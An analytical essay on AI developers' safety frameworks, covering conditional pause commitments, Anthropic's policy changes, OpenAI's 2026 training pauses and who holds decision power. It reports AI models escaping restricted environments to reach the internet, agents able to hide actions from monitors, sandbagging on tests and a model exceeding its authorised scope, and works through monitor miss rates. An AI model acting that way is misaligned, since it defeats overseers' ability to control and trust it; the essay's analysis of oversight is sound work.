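A company can publish a plan without promising to follow it. *A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) illustrates the difference with an example about an anti-war demonstration. A friend has hired a coach and wants to know whether to keep a seat for you. If you say you have decided to go, you must not mislead your friend about your intentions or how likely you are to turn up, and you must take reasonable steps to warn them if you change your mind. If you promise to go, a timely warning is not enough, because you are obliged to go.

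Owens also notes that people can announce a decision and add "but I'm not promising". The listener can still reasonably rely on the announcement. Anthropic similarly describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". On Owens's account, this removes any obligation to meet them, but Anthropic should still be sincere, have good grounds to expect to meet them, and give warning if it drops one.

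It is less clear what obligation a company takes on when it does promise something to the public. Owens thinks a promise gives its recipient authority over what the promisor does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), people owe the obligation created by a promise only to those they have promised. A company's public pledge rarely identifies anyone who could hold the company to it or release the company from it. Other philosophers, such as T. M. Scanlon, trace the obligation to the expectations a promise creates. This view is easier to apply to a company, since employees, customers and governments may all have relied on what it said.

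Thomas Hobbes thought that words were too weak to hold people to an agreement unless some power could compel them to keep it. California partly addresses this problem by requiring large AI developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A policy in a company's framework may therefore bind it in a way that the same words in a research paper would not.

AI Lab Watch recommends that companies explain their plans for various situations and distinguish these from binding commitments. This seems right, because if every published plan counted as a promise, companies would probably publish fewer of them, and outsiders would lose useful information. But it means readers have to check both whether a company has a policy for bad results and whether it can change that policy on short notice.

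### Amplified oversight as a plan entry

The entry below turns one item of a research agenda into part of a plan, to show how much a company would have to add. For amplified oversight, DeepMind's agenda suggests experiments in which models debate complex coding problems in front of human experts. The entry is also about code but uses a simpler test of AI assistance. All its values are invented.

| Field | Invented entry | Status |
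|---|---|---|
| Question | Can reviewers with an AI assistant find serious errors in long programs by the newest model? | Helps |
| Evidence | 400 programs, half of them with one planted error. An outside team plants the errors, and the reviewers don't know which programs have one | Essential |
| Threshold | Reviewers miss at most 20 of the 200 errors and raise false alarms on at most 20 of the 200 clean programs | Essential |
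| Date | June 1, 2027. Having no result by then counts as a miss | Essential |
| Owner | The chief safety officer, who can hold a training run without anyone else's approval | Essential |
| Action if met | Start the next training run, and use the method to judge the new model's output | Helps |
| Action if missed | Hold every training run larger than the last one | Essential |
| Condition for resuming | This method or a replacement meets the threshold on new programs, with at most two retests before an outside review | Helps |

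A field is essential if leaving it out would let a company that wanted to proceed do so and still claim to have followed the entry. The date is essential because without one, the company could say indefinitely that the method hadn't passed yet, and the action for a miss would never take effect. The question is useful but not essential, since readers could work it out from the evidence.

The evidence field is the hardest to fill in well. Researchers want to know whether people will be able to supervise models much more capable than themselves, but they have to imitate that gap with the people and models they have now. Shah and colleagues discuss two ways to do this. One is to hide information from the judge, but this leaves the judge's ability to reason intact, which a real gap might not. The other is to use a weaker AI model as the judge, but that model may follow arguments too poorly for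 the results to be informative. Rein (2024) tried something closer to the invented entry by having models debate about code in front of people with no coding experience, and the findings were mostly negative.

Reviewers may also accept whatever the assistant says, in which case the test would measure the assistant rather than the team. The company could check for this by having some reviewers work alone and running the assistant alone on the same programs. The limit on false alarms is needed because a reviewer who flagged every program would never miss an error.

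Any exact threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, since nobody could show that 20 missed errors is acceptable and 21 is not. But people occasionally settle on one of several options that seem equally attractive, as Bratman observes in *Two Faces of Intention*, and the resulting plans help them coordinate what they do later. A limit of 20 is much more useful to the researchers, the officer and the engineers than "a low miss rate".

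The company should state what it will do if the test is passed, even though it would probably go ahead anyway, so that critics know what it thinks a pass is enough to justify. A critic might accept that the method finds errors in code but deny that this justifies training a larger model.

There is a fairly good case for making the condition for resuming essential too. Without it, the officer could hold the training run on June 1 and release it on June 2. The entry would still be a plan, because it changes what the company does after a miss, but a weak one. Retests need a limit because a poor method can pass by luck. A method that misses 13% of errors on average has about a one in eight chance of missing 20 or fewer out of 200. With three attempts, its chance of passing at least once is nearly one in three. Even the table's limit is therefore rather generous, and a stricter company might require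 evidence that the method had changed before each retest.

A company could fill in every field and still have a worthless plan. If the threshold allowed 150 missed errors, almost any method would meet it, so the test would have almost no value. The action for missing the threshold could also change nothing. "Continue research on debate" would fill the field, but the researchers would have been doing that anyway.

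## Conditional actions: what happens if the research fails

Safety frameworks cover part of what DeepMind's agenda left to governance. Most of their conditional actions are what Holden Karnofsky called "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying the model's development or release if the safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 and privately encouraged companies to adopt it, so he isn't a neutral judge of its merits.

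The promise to delay connects these commitments to research, because safeguards may be late if nobody has worked out how to build them. Karnofsky thinks a developer in that position shouldn't release the model or even store it. The developer would probably have to pause development even earlier, once there were signs that the capability was close.

### From a warning sign to a pause

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.

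The ideal test would give the model and basic equipment to determined people with no expertise, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody could run this test, since it would involve making and releasing weapons. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or ask the model questions about biology. Answering these questions is much easier than advising someone on a weapon, so a model that does badly on them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but doing well doesn't show that it has the ability.

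If a model has the ability, the developer releases it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. The developer may resume once both protections are in place. To test the first protection, it can ask a separate team to try to break the safeguards, and accept them only if the team fails.

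Safeguards in this scheme are due when the capability arrives, not on a calendar date, so a company has to forecast the arrival and work backwards. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, so that the company acts when tests suggest the capability is near. Choosing the size of the buffer is difficult. Anthropic once required a sixfold margin but dropped it in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure.

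The scheme has a simple logical form. If C means that the model has the capability and S means that adequate safeguards are ready, the developer pauses when:

C and not S

| | Safeguards ready | Safeguards not ready |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability not reached** | Continue | Continue |
| **Capability reached** | Continue, with safeguards | Pause |

An if-then commitment specifies what happens if research fails, but only for models that have already reached the capability. In the upper right cell, the research has failed and the company keeps training more capable models.

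### What the companies say they will do

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy all include versions of these steps, but they use quite different verbs to describe them.

| Step | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical ability in one of three areas | A "critical capability level", with an alert threshold set below it | A "highly capable" model, plus a condition about rivals |
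| Test | Automated tests with preset scores, then the judgement of an internal group | "Early warning evaluations" and expert assessment | Risk assessment, published every three to six months |
| Response | At Critical, "halt further development" | At an alert, "will assess" the risk and form a response plan | "Will delay" in two scenarios, "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
| Deadline | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Mostly before external release | When one of the two scenarios applies |
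| Resuming | When OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet the Critical standard | When the company judges the remaining risk acceptable | When Anthropic has a strong safety argument or has matched its rivals, or when it loses its lead |

OpenAI's response uses the strongest verb, "halt", but "specified" weakens it, because a company can specify a safeguard long before building it. It would be unfair to read the halt clause alone, since OpenAI's framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is in development. Still, the two passages differ on when work may restart.

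OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had finished the update. Most of the old text dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

DeepMind's alert threshold is a buffer of the kind Karnofsky recommends. When a model reaches it, DeepMind "will assess" how close the model is to the dangerous level. If the risk is acceptable and the level is still distant, the response plan "may include" moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable because an alert that comes too early is not much use, but it also means DeepMind can respond to an alert by changing what triggers it. Specific safeguards "may be determined" only when a model reaches the dangerous level. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes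 the latest version as an improvement overall but criticizes its continued reliance on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

In March 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this simple rule with narrower commitments. GovAI calls this version the policy's most significant update yet.

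The new promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also count the threshold as met if AI progress had doubled in speed, for reasons that probably included the automation of research. For such a model, the commitment depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals:

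| What Anthropic knows about rivals | What it commits to if it can't show that the risk is contained |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good as theirs |
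| A rival is close and has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay |
| The evidence is unclear | Best judgement |

The third row covers the case most people worry about, and it contains no promise. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in cases the scenarios don't cover. The current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so. The company described the April changes as mostly clarifications.

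Anthropic's main reason for abandoning the simple rule is that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused, less careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic also found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid". In exchange, Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency about how it makes decisions.

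Critics object less to Anthropic's reasoning than to its departure from what it had promised. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The commenter argues that if Anthropic had always meant to follow the policy only when others did, it could have written that.

A promise to pause alone may well have been a bad promise, for the reason Anthropic gives. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it says that the situation it fears, in which a lone pause makes the world less safe, hasn't yet arisen. So it dropped the promise before finding out what would happen if it kept it, which is relevant to how much weight the remaining promises deserve.

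### How rivals' conduct changes the trigger

Anthropic's clauses add a condition. If R means that the evidence about rivals fits one of the two scenarios, Anthropic has promised to delay only when:

C and not S and R

An extra condition can only make a promised pause less likely. It also makes the promise harder to check, because an outsider would have to know what Anthropic believed about its rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic partly makes up for this by promising to publish an analysis of its competitors if it relies on their conduct to justify going ahead when the overall danger is high.

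OpenAI keeps the trigger fixed but allows itself to lower the standard for S. If it can rigorously confirm that a rival has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust" its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's, and the announcement gives outsiders a chance to object. The standard could still end up low if the rival is reckless.

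Under its framework, Google DeepMind considers rivals' models when it assesses remaining risk. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little danger if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. That may be true of any single release. But if several developers reason this way, each can cite the others' models, and the total risk can rise even though each release seems to add little.

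The promise to match careful rivals has a related weakness, which is that it can preserve strong safeguards but can't create them. If two companies make only this promise and both have weak safeguards, both can keep their word without improving anything. AI Lab Watch suggests that a company should commit to act if the others commit too. This is better suited to creating strong safeguards, because no company has to move first. Anthropic seems to accept the limits of its own clauses, since it thinks the best arrangement would be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

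### Whether any trigger is a research result

All the triggers discussed so far depend on what a model can do. A reader of DeepMind's research agenda will want to know whether a developer has promised to do anything if, for example, debate still doesn't work by 2028.

The frameworks have a few provisions of roughly this type, in which a finding about a safety method triggers a response, but the responses are mild. For example, if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it "will validate" the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the provision requires nothing further.

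OpenAI deals better with sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. If sandbagging makes a model's test results untrustworthy, OpenAI's listed response is to find a testing method that overcomes it, or else to assume that the model is as capable as it plausibly could be. A failed method then has a practical consequence, because this assumption may put the model over a threshold. But OpenAI calls this a "potential response", and it is easier to make a cautious assumption about a test score than about whether people can supervise a model.

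Anthropic once had something closer to a research deadline. It committed to designing the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current level. If the tests had been late, anyone could have noticed. Anthropic dropped the commitment in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat groups and that it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Today, if it misses one of the research goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it must discuss the failure in a Risk Report, but it doesn't have to slow down.

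A sensible argument for relying on capability triggers is that they avoid halting training before a model is dangerous. Suppose an oversight method fails its test in month 6, a model becomes dangerous in month 12, and a replacement method takes 18 months to develop. If researchers start on the replacement at once, it will be ready in month 24. A company that halts training when the method fails will lose 18 months, while one that halts only when the model becomes dangerous will lose 12. The replacement arrives on the same date either way, so halting earlier gives up six months of harmless training with no benefit.

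But the comparison depends on the second company reacting to the failure in month 6. If nothing obliges it to react and it starts on the replacement only in month 12, the pause lasts 18 months, and the executives will be under great pressure to cut it short. Suppose instead that the failure triggers a smaller response, such as moving enough researchers to the problem to develop the replacement in 12 months. The replacement would be ready in month 18, and the company would pause for only six months. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a research trigger is most useful when it comes early and requires only a small response, with the halt reserved for a dangerous model.

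The argument also assumes that the company notices when the model becomes dangerous. If the failed research was research on testing, it may not.

### Reading an agenda and a framework together

A defender of the current documents could reply that a plan doesn't have to be in one document. DeepMind has an agenda that describes the methods and a framework that controls releases, and perhaps together they form a plan.

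They do connect in one place, the safety case. If a DeepMind model reaches one of the critical levels for AI research and development, Google DeepMind has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing it, using a safety case among other evidence. The agenda lists four kinds of argument that such a case could contain. If debate had failed and left the company without good oversight, it would struggle to argue that training had given the model the intended aims. It also couldn't argue that a very capable model was unable to cause severe harm. The other two arguments rest on monitoring, which depends on oversight for its hardest cases, and on understanding the model's inner workings, which DeepMind said in 2025 was far off. A failure in research would therefore weaken the safety case, which should prevent the release.

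The connection doesn't extend to training. DeepMind requires these safeguards for external release and for high-risk uses inside the company, but "not further development". It does require adequate security for the model's weights before development continues. This security protects against theft, and a company could fully meet the requirement without knowing how to supervise the model it was about to train. So the two documents cover what DeepMind would do about releasing a model if its oversight research failed, but not whether it would train the next one.

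In 2025, outsiders had no OpenAI research agenda to compare with its framework. Anthropic's research goals and its rules for pausing are at least in the same policy, but if Anthropic misses a goal, it publishes an explanation. Whether it delays depends on how capable a model is and what rivals do. A single sentence could connect the goals to the pausing rules, but Anthropic has chosen not to make the goals binding.

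### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses between July and September 2026 are a chance to compare published conditional actions with what a company did.

In response to the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could restart, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). No capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework required this response.

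The pause in August is closer to a test of the framework. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was also on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical level.

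It's harder than it should be to tell whether OpenAI was keeping that commitment. The company gave both the July incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, although it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also delayed a significant amount of work on Astra rather than halting development, and continued some training and testing in environments that met new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that the halt no longer applied because it had now specified the safeguards, and that would be a fair reading of the framework's wording. To its credit, OpenAI acted before it was certain about Astra, which it didn't formally rate Critical until September 1.

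The condition for resuming was vague. OpenAI wanted smaller training runs to provide "more evidence of alignment" before it went ahead with the largest one, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

OpenAI announced a much better conditional action in the same August post. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule has a trigger, a test, a deadline and a response, and it assigns the decision to particular teams. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The rule applies to a single activity, such as one training run, and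 doesn't settle what the company should do if the alarms keep coming.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, which went well beyond the 30-minute rule. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed. It resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

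OpenAI explained the decision on October 23, three weeks after acting on it. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That may be a reasonable standard, but the public learned of it only after OpenAI had decided it was met. A day earlier, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups hadn't verified this.

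OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. According to press reports, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of the 2026 cases, this comes closest to a decision based on alignment research, because the tests measured what the model tended to do as well as what it could do.

OpenAI had promised very little about what it would do if a safeguard failed, but when safeguards did fail it stopped work at considerable cost. That should count in the company's favour. Someone could also cite it as evidence that written triggers are unnecessary, but a model that breaks into another company or reaches the internet is hard to ignore. If debate or some other method of oversight doesn't work, there may be no incident. Human judges would keep approving a model's answers without noticing the errors,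 and the only sign of trouble might be a disappointing experiment.

### Developments since October

OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to making its decisions depend on research. In November, it said that it now trains frontier models without live internet access, partly because of the current state of alignment research. It also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. If these measurements got worse, its safety reviewers would have grounds to stop a model from moving to the next stage.

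A later proposal from OpenAI goes further, calling on leading developers to agree to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, as reported in Ukrainian in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The first criterion would be whether developers can monitor their systems' behaviour well enough. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, so a model could reach a threshold without having shown a particular dangerous skill.

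Under such a rule, developers would have to stop at the next threshold if monitoring research failed, and no one would have to declare that it had failed. The rule would add the research trigger that the frameworks lack. For now, it is a proposal for the whole industry, and OpenAI has not promised to follow it alone.

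## Decision owners: who can act on the findings

Thirty people signed DeepMind's 2025 agenda. They include Shane Legg, one of the company's founders, but not Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind at the time, or Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Google. By signing, Shah and colleagues took responsibility for the reasoning, but they gained no authority to postpone a product, buy computers for safety experiments or stop a training run. Some may have had such authority through their jobs, but readers can't tell that from the author list.

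Google DeepMind (2025) announced the paper as "sharing our views" and "a starting point for vital conversations" with the industry. That is a normal way to present research, and it doesn't commit the company's executives to anything.

### Four roles in one decision

Suppose a company's research team runs the hypothetical test of amplified oversight and reports that reviewers missed 31 of the 200 planted errors, above the limit of 20. A safety committee advises the company to delay the next training run, but the chief executive decides whether to delay it. If the chief executive starts the run anyway, the board can overrule the decision.

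A board's power to overrule is worth much less if the board hears about the result a month after the run began. A company may also want to give different people the power to stop work and the power to restart it. Under its 30-minute rule, OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause a suspicious activity. This is sensible because a mistaken pause usually does much less harm than a mistaken restart.

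Legg co-wrote the agenda and, in April 2025, also led DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which recommends safety measures. This overlap probably helps the council understand the research. It would be more worrying if the person who produced the evidence also made the decision, because nobody else would have to examine the evidence.

### Anthropic

Anthropic assigns the roles in detail. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the company will "usually" ask trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, who later defended dropping the unilateral promise to pause.

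The policy doesn't cover a disagreement between the two. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions, so their refusal might be enough to block a model, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about a decision only after the two executives have made it. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose a majority of the board. Directors could presumably step in, as they could at any company. But the policy requires approval from the board and the Trust only when an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. The argument is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other companies' models.

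An extra check is useful here because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting. As GovAI observes, a Risk Report can also show that Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high even though it has decided to proceed. However, someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose decision the board would be checking.

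Another weakness is timing, since Anthropic may start using a new model internally between Risk Reports. It must then discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. If the model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those Anthropic has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining this. These rules help outsiders judge the decision, but they don't give anyone a chance to refuse it beforehand.

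Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements. They can't stop a model, though, and the board may finish its own review first.

In a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a commenter expects that the Trust won't be a meaningful check in practice, but argues that the board could legally dismiss the chief executive even if it expected shareholders to lose heavily. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put the public interest first if they have considered shareholders' interests through a reasonable process. The Trust has gained powers since that discussion, which was about the original policy, but most of them let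 it review decisions rather than block them.

The executives also can't change the policy alone. They propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. If a rule gets in the way of a launch, the executives need the board's agreement to remove it.

Anthropic shares its Frontier Safety Roadmap with the board and the Trust, and admits that the roadmap's goals may require sacrifices and conflict with commercial priorities. But neither body has to decide anything if the company misses a goal.

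### OpenAI

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

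This fills all four roles, and the power to overrule also has a basis outside OpenAI's own framework. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would be able to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds allowed the release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it could request delays, but declined to say whether it had ever halted a release. Outsiders therefore know that the committee has this power but have little idea how readily it would use it. The committee's power over training runs is also less clear than its power over releases.

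### Google DeepMind and Meta

The February 2025 version of DeepMind's framework left the decision to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three examples: the AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. One or more of these would approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. If a model had reached a dangerous level, the appropriate body also had to find the safety case adequate before release. DeepMind didn't specify which council would decide if they disagreed, or who could overrule them.

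The balance of power may have changed since then. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reports that employees believe a reshuffle by Pichai is moving power from DeepMind back to Google's headquarters. If DeepMind's framework named one decision owner, DeepMind would have to update the name after a reshuffle like this, and readers would learn where the authority had gone. With a phrase like "appropriate corporate governance bodies", the authority can move without any change to the text.

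The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, finds a similar gap in the 2025 agenda. He wants DeepMind to prepare for the large, sudden jumps in ability that the agenda assumes won't happen. He describes its current plan for that case as pushing a big red alarm button, and asks who "gets to and needs to push that button" and what happens afterwards. The difference between "gets to" and "needs to" matters because if a hundred employees may raise the alarm but none of them has to, each can reasonably wait for somebody more senior. Mowshowitz thinks companies need to make strong commitments in advance, because they will have little time and face a lot of pressure not to press the button.

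Meta disclosed less about who decides. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, internal and outside experts contributed to the risk assessment, and "senior-level decision-makers" reviewed it. Meta didn't name the decision-makers or give a board committee the power to overrule them.

| Company | Produces evidence | Advises | Decides | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | In-house experts | Other staff, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No explicit power; board and Trust must approve some decisions |
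| OpenAI (April 2025) | Testing teams and outside evaluators | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, advised by its safety committee |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Testing teams, sometimes outside experts | AGI Safety Council | An "appropriate" council | Not specified |
| Meta (February 2025) | Internal and outside experts | The same experts | Unnamed senior staff | Not specified |

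### Whether leadership is the bottleneck

A company can fill every cell in that table and still have executives who always choose to proceed. In the online discussion of DeepMind's 2025 paper, one commenter, who had read little beyond the extended abstract, liked the safety team's approach but thought safety at DeepMind depends more on whether leadership will accept "moderately costly things" than on the quality of the team's plans. The commenter later said the same of Anthropic. When someone asked what the safety team should do differently, the commenter answered "maybe nothing", which makes sense if the problem is outside the team.

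Another reader asked whether DeepMind would commit to halting frontier research if it lacked a robust safety case, and whether the safety team could veto development or release. Without both the commitment and the veto, this reader thought, the paper would do nothing to protect humanity from DeepMind's own actions. Under DeepMind's framework, councils decide on release, so the safety team has no formal veto. But the reader's standard seems too strict. Another participant replied that a moderate safety budget could probably improve safety a lot, even at a company that would never agree to either condition. That is plausible for tools such as AI critics that help people find bugs, because a company can use them at little cost. It's much less plausible when research shows that an oversight method fails, since the only safe response might be an expensive delay.

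Rohin Shah, the agenda's first author, describes a different bottleneck. In Robert Wiblin's summary of their podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shah says his team's main difficulty has moved from finding the ideal approach to getting obviously useful things done "inside a complicated organisation". Adding a safety feature to Gemini, Google's main AI model, means dealing with hundreds of constraints, and changing one thing can have unpredictable effects on others. He thinks this calls for relatively more software engineers. Shah stresses in the interview that his opinions are his own and not Google's. He also expects fairly ordinary alignment techniques to succeed, so he has less reason than the commenters to want a veto.

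Shah and the commenter agree that a shortage of good ideas isn't the main problem, but they differ on the remedy. More engineers would help considerably if the difficulty is mostly practical, but not much if executives reject anything that slows them down. In its announcement of the paper, DeepMind does express support, writing that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". This is only weak evidence on the commenter's point, which was about what executives would give up, because the announcement doesn't commit the company to giving up anything in particular.

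Fortune reports that DeepMind's Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release deadlines in 2026, and that three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise AI coding abilities. Google can evidently tolerate a late model, but these delays don't show whether it would hold one back for safety. Better evidence would be a case in which an executive held back a commercially ready model because a safety method had failed.

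### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to describe the internal governance practices that ensure they carry out their frameworks. They must also describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law doesn't require them to name a decision owner or to give the board a veto. Developers must also provide a channel through which employees can report dangers anonymously. Officers and directors must generally receive those reports at least once a quarter, so a warning can reach the board without going through the chief executive.

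The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more specific about responsibility. Companies that sign it agree to assign four kinds:

- **Oversight** of how the company assesses and reduces severe risks, for example by a board committee.
- **Ownership** of the risks, meaning responsibility for managing them.
- **Support and monitoring** for the people who manage them.
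- **Assurance**, or checks on whether the whole process is adequate.

These don't match the four roles exactly. An owner in the Code's sense is close to a decision owner, but the Code's overseer may lack the power to reverse a decision. Signatories must also give the responsible people suitable resources, including staff, money, information and computing power, which researchers often can't obtain for themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta declined. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act applies to companies whether they sign or not.

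Neither California nor the Code requires a research agenda. The Code comes closer to requiring a plan for future systems. Signatories must estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and outline the safeguards each tier would need. A company could do both without saying what it would do if research failed to produce those safeguards, though it would still have to judge the risk acceptable before proceeding with the model.

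### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

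An auditor could reveal that a company had ignored its own test results, but would need further powers to stop a training run. A board committee could do more if the company lets it reverse the chief executive's decisions and gives it the evidence before the run starts. OpenAI already had a committee roughly like this. The accord could make a bigger difference at Google and Meta, whose 2025 frameworks did not let any board committee overrule a decision.

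## Success criteria: what would count as enough

A board committee that gets the evidence before a training run still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. People often discuss this as if it were one question, but it combines three:

- **Did the research produce a result?** For example, a new monitor catches more bad behaviour than the old one.
- **Is the safeguard adequate for this system?** The monitor has to catch enough of what one particular model does, given the access that model has.
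- **Is the remaining risk acceptable?** Every monitor misses something, and somebody has to decide whether to live with that.

Researchers can run an experiment to find out whether one method works better than another. To judge whether a method is adequate, they also need to know how often the model misbehaves and what damage it could do. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends partly on values, and the people exposed to it may disagree with the company developing the model.

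A research project can fail without endangering anyone if the company's models are too weak to do harm. Even a successful project can leave the company far short of adequate safety.

### How a large improvement can fall short

Suppose a company uses an AI agent that attempts something seriously unauthorised ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. The company's monitor misses 40% of these attempts. After a year of work, its researchers get the miss rate down to 2%. They have closed most of the gap between the old monitor and a perfect one:

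(40 − 2) / 40 = 0.95

This would be an excellent research result. But suppose the company has decided that it can tolerate only one missed attempt a year.

| Monitor | Miss rate | Missed attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 40% | 1,460 |
| New | 2% | 73 |
| Required | About 0.027% | 1 |

The new monitor is 20 times better than the old one and still 73 times worse than the company needs.

It would also be hard to show that a monitor had met the target. Even if the monitor caught every attempt, the test would have to include about 11,000 of them for researchers to be 95% confident that the true miss rate was below 0.027%. A perfect score on a benchmark of 500 attempts would only show that the rate was probably below 0.6%.

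The same monitor could be adequate for a better-behaved agent. If the agent attempted something unauthorised only once every ten days, a monitor with a 2% miss rate would miss fewer than one attempt a year on average. Any claim that a monitor is adequate therefore has to specify which model it will monitor.

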